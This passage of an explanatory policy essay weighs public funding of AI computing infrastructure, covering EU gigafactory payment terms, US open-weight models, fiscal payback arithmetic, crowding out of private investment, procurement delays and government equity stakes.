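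The main European argument for public funding is public access. In return for its money, the public sector gets a share of each gigafactory's computing for five years, for use by start-ups, researchers and public bodies. EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Gigafactories* sets out two ways to pay: a grant at the start, or a purchase contract with payments spread over the five years. The contract protects taxpayers if the site never opens. However, the market price of computing could fall by about a third a year if chips keep improving at their recent rate. Five equal payments, set at the first year's market price, would then buy computing worth about half of what the public paid. Payments that fell over time would avoid this.

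Some kinds of AI that are useful to the public, such as open-weight models, are also hard for companies to make money from. The House Homeland Security Committee finds that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative to Chinese models at the price and performance that customers want. Producing one would not require spending on the scale of the Apollo programme. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, the same as the announced total for Genesis, though keeping up with the leading developers would cost much more now.

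American federal taxes take about 17% of GDP, so $732 billion of public spending would pay for itself, before interest, if it led to $4.3 trillion of extra output, or about 1.3% of GDP a year for ten years. OpenAI claims in its letter, based on its own analysis, that the first $1 trillion of AI infrastructure could add more than 5% to GDP over three years. That estimate covers AI investment in general. A public project should be credited only with output that private projects would not have produced.

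The main difficulty with public funding in 2026 is that private investors already want every chip that factories can make, so a government that spends another $244 billion a year may mostly raise prices. The Institute for Progress suggests that the Energy Department may be better placed to coordinate projects and reduce their risk than to lead on its own, because industry spends so much more on computing. Public money would add more in a slump, when private investors had withdrawn and chips were cheap, but voters would also be most likely to see it as a bailout then.

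Slow procurement makes the problem worse. The EU expects to choose its gigafactories in early 2027 and open them within 18 months, so a bidder that committed to its chips in November 2026 could open with hardware nearly two years old. The rules reduce this risk by letting consortia buy hardware in either phase.

Warren objects that shareholders gain if a guaranteed project succeeds, while taxpayers pay if it fails. A government can charge a fee for its guarantee or ask for shares in return. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) discusses such stakes as a way to spread the wealth that AI creates. Shares would give taxpayers part of the gains, but also give the government a financial interest in companies it regulates.
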